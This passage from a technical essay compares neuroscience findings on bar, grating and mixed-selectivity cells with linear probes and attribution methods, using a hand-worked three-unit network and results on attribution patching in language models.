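Longer gratings are much rarer. If the toy cell needed 15 alternating bars to fall silent, about the number at which real grating cells level off, the grating would appear in one image in 32,768. Covariance analysis would not help much, because the suppression would change the variance along the grating pattern by less than 0.002, which would take about six million spikes to detect.

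This conclusion comes from a model, not from recordings of a bar cell. It probably exaggerates the problem, because the toy cell responds only to a perfect grating, whereas a real cell might also respond to imperfect gratings, which appear in noise more often.

### Hidden filters in monkey V1

The nearest parallel in real neurons comes from *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields* (Rust, Schwartz and colleagues, 2005). The researchers recorded from 18 simple and 41 complex cells in anaesthetised macaques while showing rows of 8 to 32 bars, each randomly black or white and aligned with the cell's preferred orientation. A new row appeared every 10 milliseconds for up to 80 minutes, and each cell fired 55,000 spikes on average.

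For one typical complex cell, the spike-triggered average was weak, as the energy model predicts. The covariance revealed seven excitatory and seven suppressive filters, whereas the energy model has two excitatory filters and no suppressive ones. Simple cells also had more filters than expected. All 18 had between one and three excitatory filters in addition to the spike-triggered average.

Over two-thirds of the cells (41 of 59) had suppressive filters, and at its strongest the suppression cut the response by 63% on average. These filters don't appear in the spike-triggered average, because a pattern and its negative suppress the cell equally. In cells that prefer one direction of movement, most of the suppressive filters were tuned to the opposite direction, so they help determine what the cell responds to, as the grating term does in the bar cell model.

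Rust and colleagues checked the filters by showing them to the cells as short movies. The energy model predicted almost no response to the complex cell's sixth excitatory filter, but the cell responded strongly. Adding a suppressive filter to an excitatory one reduced the response, as the full model predicted.

The number of filters detected depends on the amount of data, so these counts are minimums. An earlier study of complex cells in cats found only two excitatory filters in most cells and no suppressive ones, which Rust and colleagues attribute mainly to its having fewer spikes. *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, which applied covariance analysis to cat complex cells viewing natural images, found two filters in 17 of 26 cells and one in the others. The bars in the macaque experiment covered little more than the region that excites the cell, so suppression from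 a wide surround, as in Blakemore and Tobin's cat cell, would have been hard to detect.

### Pattern cells in rats

In some cells, a linear map looks reasonable but leads to the wrong conclusion. Matteucci, Bellacosa Marotti and colleagues (2023), in *Truly pattern*, studied how cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised rats respond to plaids, which are two superimposed gratings drifting in different directions. Component cells fire when either grating moves in their preferred direction, while pattern cells fire when the plaid as a whole does.

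A linear filter with short, wide stripes looks like a pattern cell, because it is so broadly tuned that its responses to the two gratings in a plaid merge into one peak. Rat pattern cells might therefore have been doing nothing nonlinear. To test this, Matteucci and colleagues mapped each cell with the spike-triggered average and used the map in a linear-nonlinear model, which applies one linear filter followed by a fixed nonlinear function. They compared the model's predictions for gratings and plaids with the cell's real responses.

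Most of the 58 component cells remained component cells in the model's predictions, and none became a pattern cell. All 17 pattern cells lost their classification, and many became component cells. This was hard to foresee from the averages. They had somewhat lower contrast for pattern cells than for component cells, but many showed a well-structured receptive field.

Matteucci and colleagues then described the same cells as weighted sums of units in DorsalNet, an artificial network trained to predict how a virtual agent is moving from what the agent sees. Using only the network's pattern units, they preserved the classification of almost 70% of the rat pattern cells. The comparison with the linear filters favours the network, because they fitted the weights in these sums to responses to gratings and plaids but estimated the filters from responses to noise. However, DorsalNet's component units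 had the same advantage and preserved the classification of fewer than 30%. A weighted sum could therefore describe the pattern cells if its units had already combined the two gratings.

### Predicting responses to natural images

Researchers can also measure what linear maps miss by predicting a cell's responses to new photographs. They usually score a model by the share of explainable variance it predicts. Explainable variance excludes the variation in a cell's responses to repeats of the same image.

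Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, recorded from two awake macaques and compared four models. The simplest was a linear-nonlinear model. Another combined Gabor filters, the striped filters of simple cells, with the squared pairs of the energy model. The other two were convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in the image. One was trained on the neural recordings, and the other, VGG-19, was trained to classify photographs. For VGG-19, Cadena and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of one layer's units, followed by an exponential function, to each neuron's responses.

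In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025), Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues later fitted smaller networks to the same monkey data and to a much larger set of mouse recordings.

| Recordings | Model | Explainable variance predicted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey, 166 neurons | Linear-nonlinear | 16.3% | Cadena and colleagues |
| Monkey, 166 neurons | Gabor filters and squared pairs | 45.6% | Cadena and colleagues |
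| Monkey, 166 neurons | Three-layer network trained on the neurons | 49.8% | Cadena and colleagues |
| Monkey, 166 neurons | VGG-19, fifth layer | 51.6% | Cadena and colleagues |
| Monkey, 166 neurons | Two-layer network trained on the neurons | 56% | Du and colleagues |
| Mouse, 14,504 neurons | Linear-nonlinear | 31% | Du and colleagues |
| Mouse, 14,504 neurons | Two-layer network trained on the neurons | 71% | Du and colleagues |

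The linear-nonlinear model did badly in both species. In the monkeys, though, most of the improvement over it came from the Gabor model, which added 29 percentage points, while the best network added only about 10 more. Much of what the linear-nonlinear model missed was therefore the kind of behaviour the energy model already describes.

Cadena and colleagues concluded that a good model of V1 needs at least four nonlinear steps. Du and colleagues found evidence against this: a model with two convolutional layers predicted the same neurons at least as well. Part of the remaining nonlinearity may be the division by neighbouring activity that Heeger and colleagues proposed. In *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, a model with this division closed about half the gap between a simpler model and the best networks on the same data.

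Researchers now also use such networks in place of the neurons, to test more images than an animal could view. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) does this for 438 macaque V1 neurons, 84% of those recorded. It includes only neurons whose predicted responses had a correlation above 0.4 with their average measured responses. This threshold is lenient, since a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variance.

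### The case for linear mapping

Linear maps work for many simple cells. In *Spatial summation in the receptive fields of simple cells*, 32 of 47 cat simple cells responded to drifting gratings as a rectified linear filter would. The study's receptive-field maps made with thin lines also agreed well with maps calculated from the cells' sensitivity to gratings. This is a demanding test because the two stimuli are very different.

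This is consistent with Rust and colleagues' finding of extra filters in every simple cell. The species and the tests differed, and a cell can have weak additional filters while one linear filter accounts for most of its response to a grating.

A linear map can also be a starting point for finding nonlinear behaviour. *Coding of chromatic spatial contrast by macaque V1 neurons* used the spike-triggered average to find two distinct parts of each receptive field in 98 neurons, then stimulated the parts separately and together. Many neurons added the two signals linearly, but a significant proportion combined them in ways that no fixed nonlinear output function could explain.

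Linear maps are probably also more accurate in V1 than they would be further along the visual system. *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model* (2025) used the gradients of a model of human brain-imaging data to estimate how nonlinear each area's responses are, and found that V1's were the least nonlinear. But each brain-imaging measurement pools very many neurons, so it could easily hide a few strongly nonlinear cells.

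The choice of stimuli matters as much as the choice of model. If the images never trigger a cell's suppression, neither a deep network nor a linear filter can learn it from the responses. Cadena and colleagues found that their networks predicted responses to photographs about equally well after training on photographs or on any of four types of synthetic texture. However, all these images were small patches that faded out towards the edge and stimulated mainly the centre of the receptive field, so they were poorly suited to finding suppression by a wide grating. To find bar cells, an experimenter would need to add single bars and balanced gratings of many spacings to the noise, whichever model they planned to fit.

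## Probing a small network that contains a bar cell

In a network small enough to work out by hand, we can see at which layer a linear probe can read the property that a bar cell detects.

### The network

The image has three bar positions, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each with the value 1 if it holds a bar and 0 if it doesn't. The network has three units:

s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

g = max(0, s − 1)

b = max(0, s − 2g)

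The first layer has two units, s and g. Unit s counts the bars, and unit g is a grating unit, which responds only to two or more bars. The second layer has one unit, b, which is a bar cell with the same formula as the one in Petkov and Kruizinga's model. Here s takes the place of the complex cell, g takes the place of the grating cell, and α = 2.

| Image | s | g | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
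| One bar | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two bars | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Three bars (full grating) | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Unit b is a bar cell only if every bar has the same brightness. It responds only to the total brightness, so it outputs 1 for two bars at half brightness and 0 for one bar at double brightness. This doesn't matter when bars are either on or off.

### Why a probe on the pixels fails

Suppose a researcher wants to read the property "isolated bar" and has five images: the blank, the three single bars and the full grating. A linear probe on the pixels computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b₀. (The constant is b₀ here because b is the bar cell.) To be right about all five images, it must satisfy

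- b₀ < 0, for the blank
- w₁ + b₀ > 0, w₂ + b₀ > 0 and w₃ + b₀ > 0, for the single bars
- w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + b₀ < 0, for the grating.

Adding the three conditions for the single bars gives w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + 3b₀ > 0. Therefore w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + b₀ > −2b₀, which is positive because b₀ is negative. This contradicts the condition for the grating, so no such probe exists.

Geometry also explains why a linear probe fails here. The average of the three single-bar images has a brightness of 1/3 at every position, so it lies a third of the way from the blank to the grating. A linear probe that classified all five images correctly would have to give this average a positive score, because the three single-bar images have positive scores, and a negative score, because the blank and the grating have negative ones. No such probe exists, so more training examples or a better fitting method would not help.

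The probe can get at most four out of five right. It misclassifies only the grating when all weights are 1 and b₀ = −0.5, and only the blank when all weights are −1 and b₀ = 1.5. Other settings misclassify only one of the single bars. Logistic regression, a common way to fit a yes-or-no probe, misclassifies the blank. It gives the blank a 74% probability of containing an isolated bar, compared with 63% for a single bar and 37% for the grating.

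The probe can be fitted so that its error falls on any one of the images, so its accuracy depends on how often each image appears. If gratings make up 1% of the images and every other image is more common, a pixel probe can reach 99% accuracy by misclassifying every grating. A researcher who looked only at the accuracy would conclude that isolated bars are almost perfectly readable from the pixels, even though the probe fails on the only images that distinguish a bar cell from a brightness detector.

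### Changing the images

The failure also depends on having all five images. With only the centre bar and the full grating, a pixel probe can separate them easily, for example with 1 − x₁ − x₃, which is 1 for the bar and −1 for the grating. This probe detects empty flanking positions rather than an isolated bar, so it would classify a blank image as a bar and miss a bar on the left or right.

As in the earlier example with two bar positions, removing only the blank makes the property readable from total brightness. A probe with three weights and a constant has four adjustable numbers, so it can fit any labels on four images unless they lie in one plane. Similarly, a probe on a layer of 1,000 units can usually fit any labels on up to 1,001 inputs. A perfect score on a small set of training images is therefore poor evidence that the layer contains the property.

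### What one rectified unit adds

A probe on the first layer can succeed with

s − 2g − 0.25.

This gives −0.25 for the blank, 0.75 for a single bar, −0.25 for two bars and −1.25 for the grating, so it classifies all eight possible images correctly. On the second layer, the probe b − 0.5 is enough.

The probe needs both s and g to pick out the single bars. A threshold on s can't separate 1 from both 0 and 3, and g is 0 for both the blank and a single bar. Together, s and g place the blank at (0, 0), the single bars at (1, 0) and the grating at (3, 2). These points form a triangle, so a straight line can separate any one of them from the other two. If g were simply s − 1, without rectification, all three points would lie on one line with the single bars in the middle, and the probe would fail again. It would also fail with any number of units that only add up pixels.

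So a linear probe fails to detect the property in the pixels but detects it one layer later, because the nonlinear unit has computed it by then.

The probe succeeds at s and g, one layer before the bar cell. A linear probe can always detect whether a rectified unit is active from the layer that feeds it, because a unit max(0, v·h + c) is active exactly when v·h + c is positive, and v·h + c is itself a linear probe on the layer h. The probe on s and g would still be right about every image if b were deleted from the network. Its success shows that the network has the inputs a bar cell needs, but not that it ever combines them.

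Later layers can also lose information. A linear probe can read "full grating" from the pixels and from the first layer, but not from b, which is 0 for both the grating and the blank. The table compares what linear probes can read from different sets of units. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to label the five images yes or no, and the last column shows how many of them a linear probe can reproduce.

| Units | Best score for "isolated bar" | Labellings a linear probe can reproduce |
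|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 4 of 5 | 30 of 32 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ and g | 5 of 5 | 32 of 32 |
| s and g | 5 of 5 | 8 of 32 |
| b | 5 of 5 | 4 of 32 |

A linear probe on the pixels fails only on "isolated bar" and its opposite. A linear probe on the first layer can read far fewer labellings, because s and g are the same for all three single bars, so no probe on that layer can identify which bar was shown. Adding g to the pixels lets a linear probe read every labelling.

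Petkov and Kruizinga argue that the advantage of having separate bar and grating cells in the visual cortex is that the pair makes contours and texture explicit, or "immediately accessible for interpretation without the need for further processing". Linear readability is one way to make this precise. In the small network, s already determines whether there is an isolated bar, and g adds no information because it is a function of s. But a cell that could only add up its inputs and apply a threshold would need g to detect the bar.

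A more powerful probe could work without g. Lee and Kondor's second-degree probes include squared terms, so they can use the formula s(2 − s) − 0.5, which is positive only for a single bar and depends only on the pixels. The network then doesn't need to compute the combination, because the probe does.

### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists who study the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and working memory, describe units like g as having nonlinear mixed selectivity. A neuron has pure selectivity if its response depends on a single aspect of the task, as each pixel depends on one bar. It has linear mixed selectivity if it adds up the effects of several aspects, as s does, and nonlinear mixed selectivity if it combines them in any other way. Neurons of the last type are hard to describe individually, but they can greatly increase what a linear readout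 can extract from the population.

An influential experiment measured this increase in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two objects one after the other and had to remember the objects and their order. It then had either to recognise the sequence when it appeared again or to look at the two objects in the right order when they appeared with a third. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two types of test gave 24 conditions. The researchers analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex, combining responses from different sessions because they had not recorded all the neurons at once.

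A linear decoder (a linear probe on recorded neurons) could identify the type of test, the first object or the second object with nearly 100% accuracy. The researchers then added noise that made each neuron's average response the same for both types of test, while preserving differences between individual conditions. By the usual definition, no neuron was selective for the type of test after this change. The decoder's accuracy fell to chance early in the trial, but rose as the monkey had more objects to remember. It also rose with the number of neurons.

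This is possible only with nonlinear mixing. If each neuron added up separate effects of the objects and the test, equalising the averages would remove all information about the test. Even with nonlinear mixing, a linear decoder can't classify every condition correctly if the averages are exactly equal, because its average score is the same for both tests. But it can classify most conditions correctly, just as the pixel probe can classify four images out of five.

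The researchers also counted how many ways of dividing the 24 conditions into two groups a linear decoder could learn, as in the last column of the table above. There are 2²⁴ possible divisions, or about 16.8 million. They used the base-2 logarithm of the count as a measure of dimensionality, so the maximum was 24. In the delay after the second object, the estimate approached this maximum as they added neurons. They had recorded 237 neurons and created more by swapping the object labels in the existing data. For simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same amount of noise, the estimate stayed below 8.

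When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall test, dimensionality fell, although a decoder could still identify both objects as accurately as on correct trials. This drop remained when the researchers subtracted the linear part of each neuron's response, but was no longer significant when they subtracted the nonlinear part. This fits the idea that the monkeys needed the nonlinear combinations to choose their response, but the evidence is correlational because nobody altered the combinations to see whether the monkeys would then make mistakes.

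Nonlinear mixing may be more common in some experiments than in others. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* found a limited amount in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and even less in the posterior parietal cortex.

Training may explain part of the disagreement. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 neurons in two macaques from their first session on a new task (*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*). The monkeys saw a colour (blue or green) and then a shape (square or diamond). They received a reward after blue and square or after green and diamond. This is an "exclusive or" (XOR) rule, because the reward comes when exactly one of "blue" and "diamond" is true. As with the isolated bar, no weighted sum of a pure colour signal and a pure shape signal can predict the reward.

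At first, a linear decoder could read colour, shape and the XOR combination, and the neurons' preferences looked like a random mixture of the three. Over about five weeks, decoding of colour and shape became less accurate while decoding of XOR did not. Decoding of the shapes' width, which had nothing to do with the reward, also became less accurate. With two colours, two shapes and two widths, there are 35 ways to split the eight combinations into two equal groups, and average decoding accuracy over all 35 fell.

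The population at first resembled a layer of the small network that keeps the pixels and adds g, then became more like a layer that contains only b. A colour probe would therefore have scored lower later in training, even though the monkeys still needed the colour to predict the reward.

XOR and reward coincided in this task, so the decoder might have been reading the monkeys' expectation of a reward. To address this, Wójcik and colleagues added a second pair of colours that followed the same rule, and decoded activity from before the shape appeared, when the monkeys couldn't yet know whether a reward was coming. They found the same change. Decoding of which pair a colour belonged to got worse, while decoding of what the colour implied about the shapes stayed stable. By the end, a decoder trained on the old colours also worked on the new ones.

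Wójcik and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiments found high dimensionality partly because of how the monkeys learned. Many experimenters teach a task in pieces or keep changing which information matters, and this could encourage the cortex to keep information it doesn't currently need.

### Looking for bar and grating units in image networks

Nobody appears to have published a direct test for bar cells or grating cells in a trained image network, which would compare each unit's responses to single bars and balanced gratings. The closest work tests related properties.

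In *Generalizing biological surround suppression based on center surround similarity* (2023), Pan, DeForge and Schwartz used gratings to study AlexNet and VGG16, two networks that classify photographs. For each unit, they found the grating that it responded to most strongly and enlarged it until the response reached at least 95% of its peak. They kept this patch in the centre and surrounded it with a second grating at various orientations. In most layers, the surround reduced the average response most when its orientation matched the centre's. An untrained network did not show this pattern, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

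In some units, especially in late layers, the most suppressive surround changed when the centre changed. Cavanaugh and colleagues found something similar in broadly tuned V1 cells, and Petkov and Kruizinga's bar cell model can't reproduce this effect. Pan and colleagues attribute the suppression partly to units that sum rectified outputs from the previous layer with positive and negative weights. Unit b in the small network combines s and g in the same way.

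These results make bar cells in image networks plausible, but the units in this experiment responded to a patch of grating, which a bar cell should not do. The units also varied a lot. Some responded to the surround alone, and in others the most suppressive orientation did not match the centre.

InceptionV1, another image classifier, also contains candidate bar cells. Researchers sorted the units in its first five layers into families and described about a quarter of the units in the third layer as line detectors, which prefer a single long line to the striped pattern of a Gabor filter. The second layer contains units that resemble complex cells, so the third layer has the inputs a bar cell needs. However, the researchers based the families mainly on the images that excite each unit and on the weights between units. Preferring a line to a few stripes doesn't make a unit a bar cell, since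 even a linear filter can do that.

Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, came closest to collecting the necessary data. Fu showed 33,984 black or white bars and 113,280 grating patches to units in AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18 to locate each unit's receptive field rather than to compare its responses to bars and gratings. These bars appeared on backgrounds of the opposite brightness, which would complicate a comparison, but Fu also used a larger set of bars on the same grey background as the gratings. Comparing each unit's best bar from that set with its best grating would be a reasonable first search for bar cells.

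Such a search would probably work best in the early layers. Fu found that bars did not reliably map receptive fields beyond the early to middle layers, because they excited the units there less than natural images did. A unit in a late layer that does not respond to gratings may not respond to bars either.

Other experiments have looked for end-stopping, the preference for short lines that Hubel and Wiesel found in hypercomplex cells. *Recurrent networks improve neural response prediction and provide insights* (2021) tested for it with bars of increasing length in networks that predict neurons' responses. In *FP-nets as novel deep networks inspired by vision*, Grüning, Martinetz and Barth (2022) built networks in which some units multiply the outputs of two learned filters, which is a direct way to require both features. After training, these units were end-stopped to different degrees. Replacing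 a few blocks of ResNet-50 with blocks of this kind lowered its ImageNet error from 23.61% to 23.24% and slightly increased its number of parameters.

Grüning and colleagues first tried to measure end-stopping with lines and line ends, as physiologists do. This was unreliable because the filters covered only 3 × 3 pixels and the network skipped positions in the image, so they instead compared the responses to the edges and corners of bright and dark squares. A search for bar cells could have the same problem, since a fine grating may disappear or change its spacing when a network samples every second pixel.

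Testing units one at a time would also not show whether "isolated bar" is linearly readable, because a layer can make the property readable without containing a bar cell, as the small network does, if its units respond differently enough to bars and gratings. To test whether it is readable, a researcher could train a probe at each layer on blanks, single bars and gratings, and report the errors separately for each type of image.

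## Attribution methods applied to a bar cell and to large models

Attribution methods score how much each input or internal component contributed to a particular output, and most give each input a single number. For the bar cell in the small network above, four of the most common methods give every bar in a full grating a score of zero, even though the cell's response depends only on the bars.

### Four scores for a full grating

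Written as one formula, the bar cell's response is

f(x) = max(0, s − 2·max(0, s − 1)), where s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃.

As s increases from 0, the response rises to 1 at s = 1, falls to 0 at s = 2 and stays there. The output to explain is the response to the full grating, x = (1, 1, 1), which is 0.

Gradient times input multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

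At s = 3 the response is flat, so the slope is 0 and every bar scores 0.

Occlusion removes one input and records the difference:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to 0).

Removing one bar leaves two, and the cell doesn't respond to two bars either. Every bar scores 0 − 0 = 0.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), does not rely on the slope at a single point. It starts from a baseline image x′, fades in the real image, and averages the slope along the way:

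(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

With a blank baseline, s rises steadily from 0 to 3. The slope is 1 for the first third of the path, −1 for the second third and 0 for the last, so the average slope is 0. The spike-triggered average is also an average gradient, but over noise images instead of along a line.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. The method adds the inputs to the blank image one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each input makes when its turn comes. For n inputs,

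φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(T and i) − f(T) ],

where T runs over all sets of the other inputs and f(T) is the response when only the inputs in T are present. The first bar to arrive raises the response by 1, the second lowers it by 1 and the third changes nothing. Each bar comes first, second and third equally often, so its score is (1 − 1 + 0)/3 = 0.

Yet removing any two bars from the grating raises the response from 0 to 1. A unit that always outputs 0 would get the same scores.

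### Why the bars cancel out

Gradient times input and occlusion give zero because they test only small changes to the grating, and these don't affect the response. The other two methods detect the bars' effects, but they satisfy completeness, which means their scores must sum to the difference between the response to the image and the response to the baseline. Both responses are zero here, so the scores sum to zero, and because the three bars are interchangeable, each bar scores zero. Any other complete method that gives interchangeable inputs equal scores would also give zero.

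The zeros don't come from the sharp corners in f either. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that integrated gradients scores for networks with rectification agree with the scores for smooth approximations of those networks.

What the scores leave out is the interaction between bars, the part of their joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects. Writing f(12) for the response to bars 1 and 2 together, the interaction of the pair is

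f(12) − f(1) − f(2) + f(blank) = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

Each bar alone produces a response of 1, and the two together produce 2 less than the sum. The interaction changes if the third bar is present throughout:

f(123) − f(13) − f(23) + f(3) = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1.

This describes what happens at the grating, where removing either bar has no effect but removing both raises the response by 1.

For bars that are either on or off, all the effects fit into one expression:

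f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 3x₁x₂x₃.

The Shapley value divides each product equally among the bars in it. A bar gets 1 for its own term, −1 from each of its two pairs and 1 from the triple. These add up to 0, so the bar's Shapley value doesn't show that it has three substantial effects.

A different baseline can make the effect visible. If integrated gradients starts from the full grating and moves to an image with only bar 1, s falls from 3 to 1. The response stays at 0 for the first half of the path and rises to 1 in the second half. Bars 2 and 3, which fade out, each score 0.5, and bar 1 scores 0. These scores correctly credit the rise to the removal of the two bars. But to choose this baseline, a researcher would already have to suspect that a single bar is the right comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan acknowledged in their conclusion that they had not addressed the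 broader problem of interactions between input features.

### What a score of zero implies

A score of 0 can also mislead about the effect of a single bar. In an image with only bars 1 and 2, the response is again 0, and both integrated gradients and Shapley values again give each bar 0, but this time removing either bar raises the response to 1. Occlusion gets this case right, with a score of −1 for each bar.

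Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem affects every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear in their sense if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on the function of that input. Integrated gradients and SHAP (a widely used method based on Shapley values) have both properties.

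Their proof takes any score for a feature, and any way the output might vary as that feature moves within a small range around its current value, and constructs a model that has both. The model follows the chosen behaviour within the range and bends outside it, where the baseline lies, to give the chosen score. In the worst case, a user who sees only the score therefore can't do better than guess whether raising the feature would raise the output, or whether the feature matters at all. The result applies only to model families flexible enough to contain such functions, which include networks with rectification.

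Bilodeau and colleagues criticise one application in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria for a clinical trial had no effect on the trial's estimated hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

Training does not choose networks to fool attribution methods, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on eight standard datasets. They compared the attribution scores with how the output changed when they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing at predicting the direction of change and at finding the features the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients and two other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

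The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they don't use a baseline, and they are reliable for small enough changes to the input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs, which for the bar cell means eight images.

### Attribution patching

Researchers often want to score a language model's internal components, and the standard test is activation patching. It uses two prompts, such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" and a version with different names. While the model processes the first prompt, the researcher replaces one component's activation a with its value a′ from the second and measures the change in some output M, such as the log-probability of "Jessica".

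Each component needs its own run. In the language model Chinchilla 70B, a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) involves 2.7 billion neuron activations, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from the gradient:

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a.

Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model give the estimate for every component at once. The formula is gradient times input with the input replaced by a difference, so it has the same weakness where the output is flat.

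In the small network, for example, the full grating gives s = 3, g = 2 and b = max(0, 3 − 4) = 0. Changing g to 0, its value for a single bar, while keeping s at 3 raises b to 3. But the sum inside b's rectification is −1 at the grating, so a small change in g has no effect on b. The gradient is therefore 0, and attribution patching gives an estimated effect of 0 for g.

Kramár and colleagues found the same kind of false negative in Pythia, a family of language models, mostly in attention heads. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight between 0 and 1 and collects information in proportion to these weights. When one token already has nearly all the weight, a small change to the head's inputs barely changes the weights, but a swap may shift the weight to another token. They fixed this by recomputing the attention weights exactly after each swap and using the gradient only for the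 rest of the network. For all heads together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The same fix would work in the small network, where recomputing b after changing g gives the correct 3.

Cancellation causes a second kind of false negative. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through its effect on later layers, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total drops to 0.1. Kramár and colleagues run the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They highlight three neurons that this method found and the original estimate missed. For two of them, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the total effect, as cancellation would predict, but the third had no direct effect.

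With these repairs, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any alternative they tested. They measured only how well it ranked components, not how close its estimates were to the true effects, because they assumed a researcher would check the top of the list with exact patching.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error of attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. Most of the error came from nonlinear steps further along the network rather than at the patched component. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

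Their correction adds a second-order term,

½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to a. For large swaps they divide the path from a to a′ into several steps and correct each one. The table gives errors for a selection of their tests. "Names" is the task in the example above, "years" asks the model to complete a range of years with a later one, and "facts" asks it to complete a factual statement.

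| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.4% | 0.6% | not tested |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The correction helps a great deal on some tasks but hardly at all on facts. Integrated gradients along the same path did no better there, with an error of 63.9% for Pythia-410M. This is surprising because, with enough steps, the method must reproduce the exact effect of a swap. Either the output changes very abruptly along the path, or the comparison contains another source of error.

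One missed component was L4H11, a GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated words. It had the seventh-largest true effect on the names task, but attribution patching underestimated this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it to 12th, inside the group of 20 heads that Zhang and Wang were trying to recover.

Correcting only the components whose second-order term is large compared with the first estimate saves computation. In Pythia-410M, flagging components where the ratio of the second-order term to the first estimate exceeded 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

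This procedure always flags an estimate of zero, so it would flag g at the grating. However, the one-step correction would add nothing, because the curvature there is also zero. Five steps would give 2.4 instead of the true 3. Zhang and Wang's error bounds assume a smooth network, which this one is not, but a smooth network can also have nearly flat regions.

Other groups have found that the quality of gradient estimates depends heavily on the task. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores methods by how well the components they rank highest preserve a model's behaviour. On four tests of subject–verb agreement, gradient times input scored between 1.10 and 1.26, almost the same as integrated gradients. On each of four arithmetic tests, it scored 0.14, while integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20. In *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models balance parentheses,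 the researchers tried a version of attribution patching for connections between components. It did not account for enough of the model's performance, so they went back to exact patching.

A compromise is to measure a few components exactly and use the results to correct the estimates for the others. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) make 256 exact measurements per layer. They use some to measure a representative sample of neurons, and add the median error of that sample's estimates to every unmeasured estimate. They use the rest on the neurons with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates.

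They also tried learning each component's typical error from earlier prompts. For averages over many prompts, this cut the error by 75% to 79% on factual statements but raised it by 52% on the names task in one of the two models.

This method would probably miss a neuron like g. Its estimate is zero, so it would never be among the neurons with the largest estimates, and a sample of 64 from a layer of 14,336 neurons has a 1 in 224 chance of including it. The median correction would not help, because it describes the typical neuron.

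Even with perfect estimates, these methods would assign zero to each bar of the grating, because they predict the effect of changing one component at a time, and removing one bar has no effect. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues point out that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee that a circuit (a group of components that work together) will behave as expected when a researcher intervenes on all of it.

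### Finding interactions in language models

The general definition of an interaction extends the formula for pairs. For a set S of inputs, and a set T of other inputs that stay present, it is

Σ_L (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · f(T and L),

where L runs over all subsets of S. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, explain that the usual indices average this quantity over T with different weights. For a pair of bars, the two possible contexts give −2 and 1, and the Shapley interaction is their average, −0.5.

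An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ⁿ combinations of n inputs. Until 2025, methods that measured interactions could handle about 20 inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) raised this to about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter. The method hides, or "masks", selected words and runs the model on the rest. It chooses the masks with an error-correcting code so that the large interactions can be decoded from the outputs.

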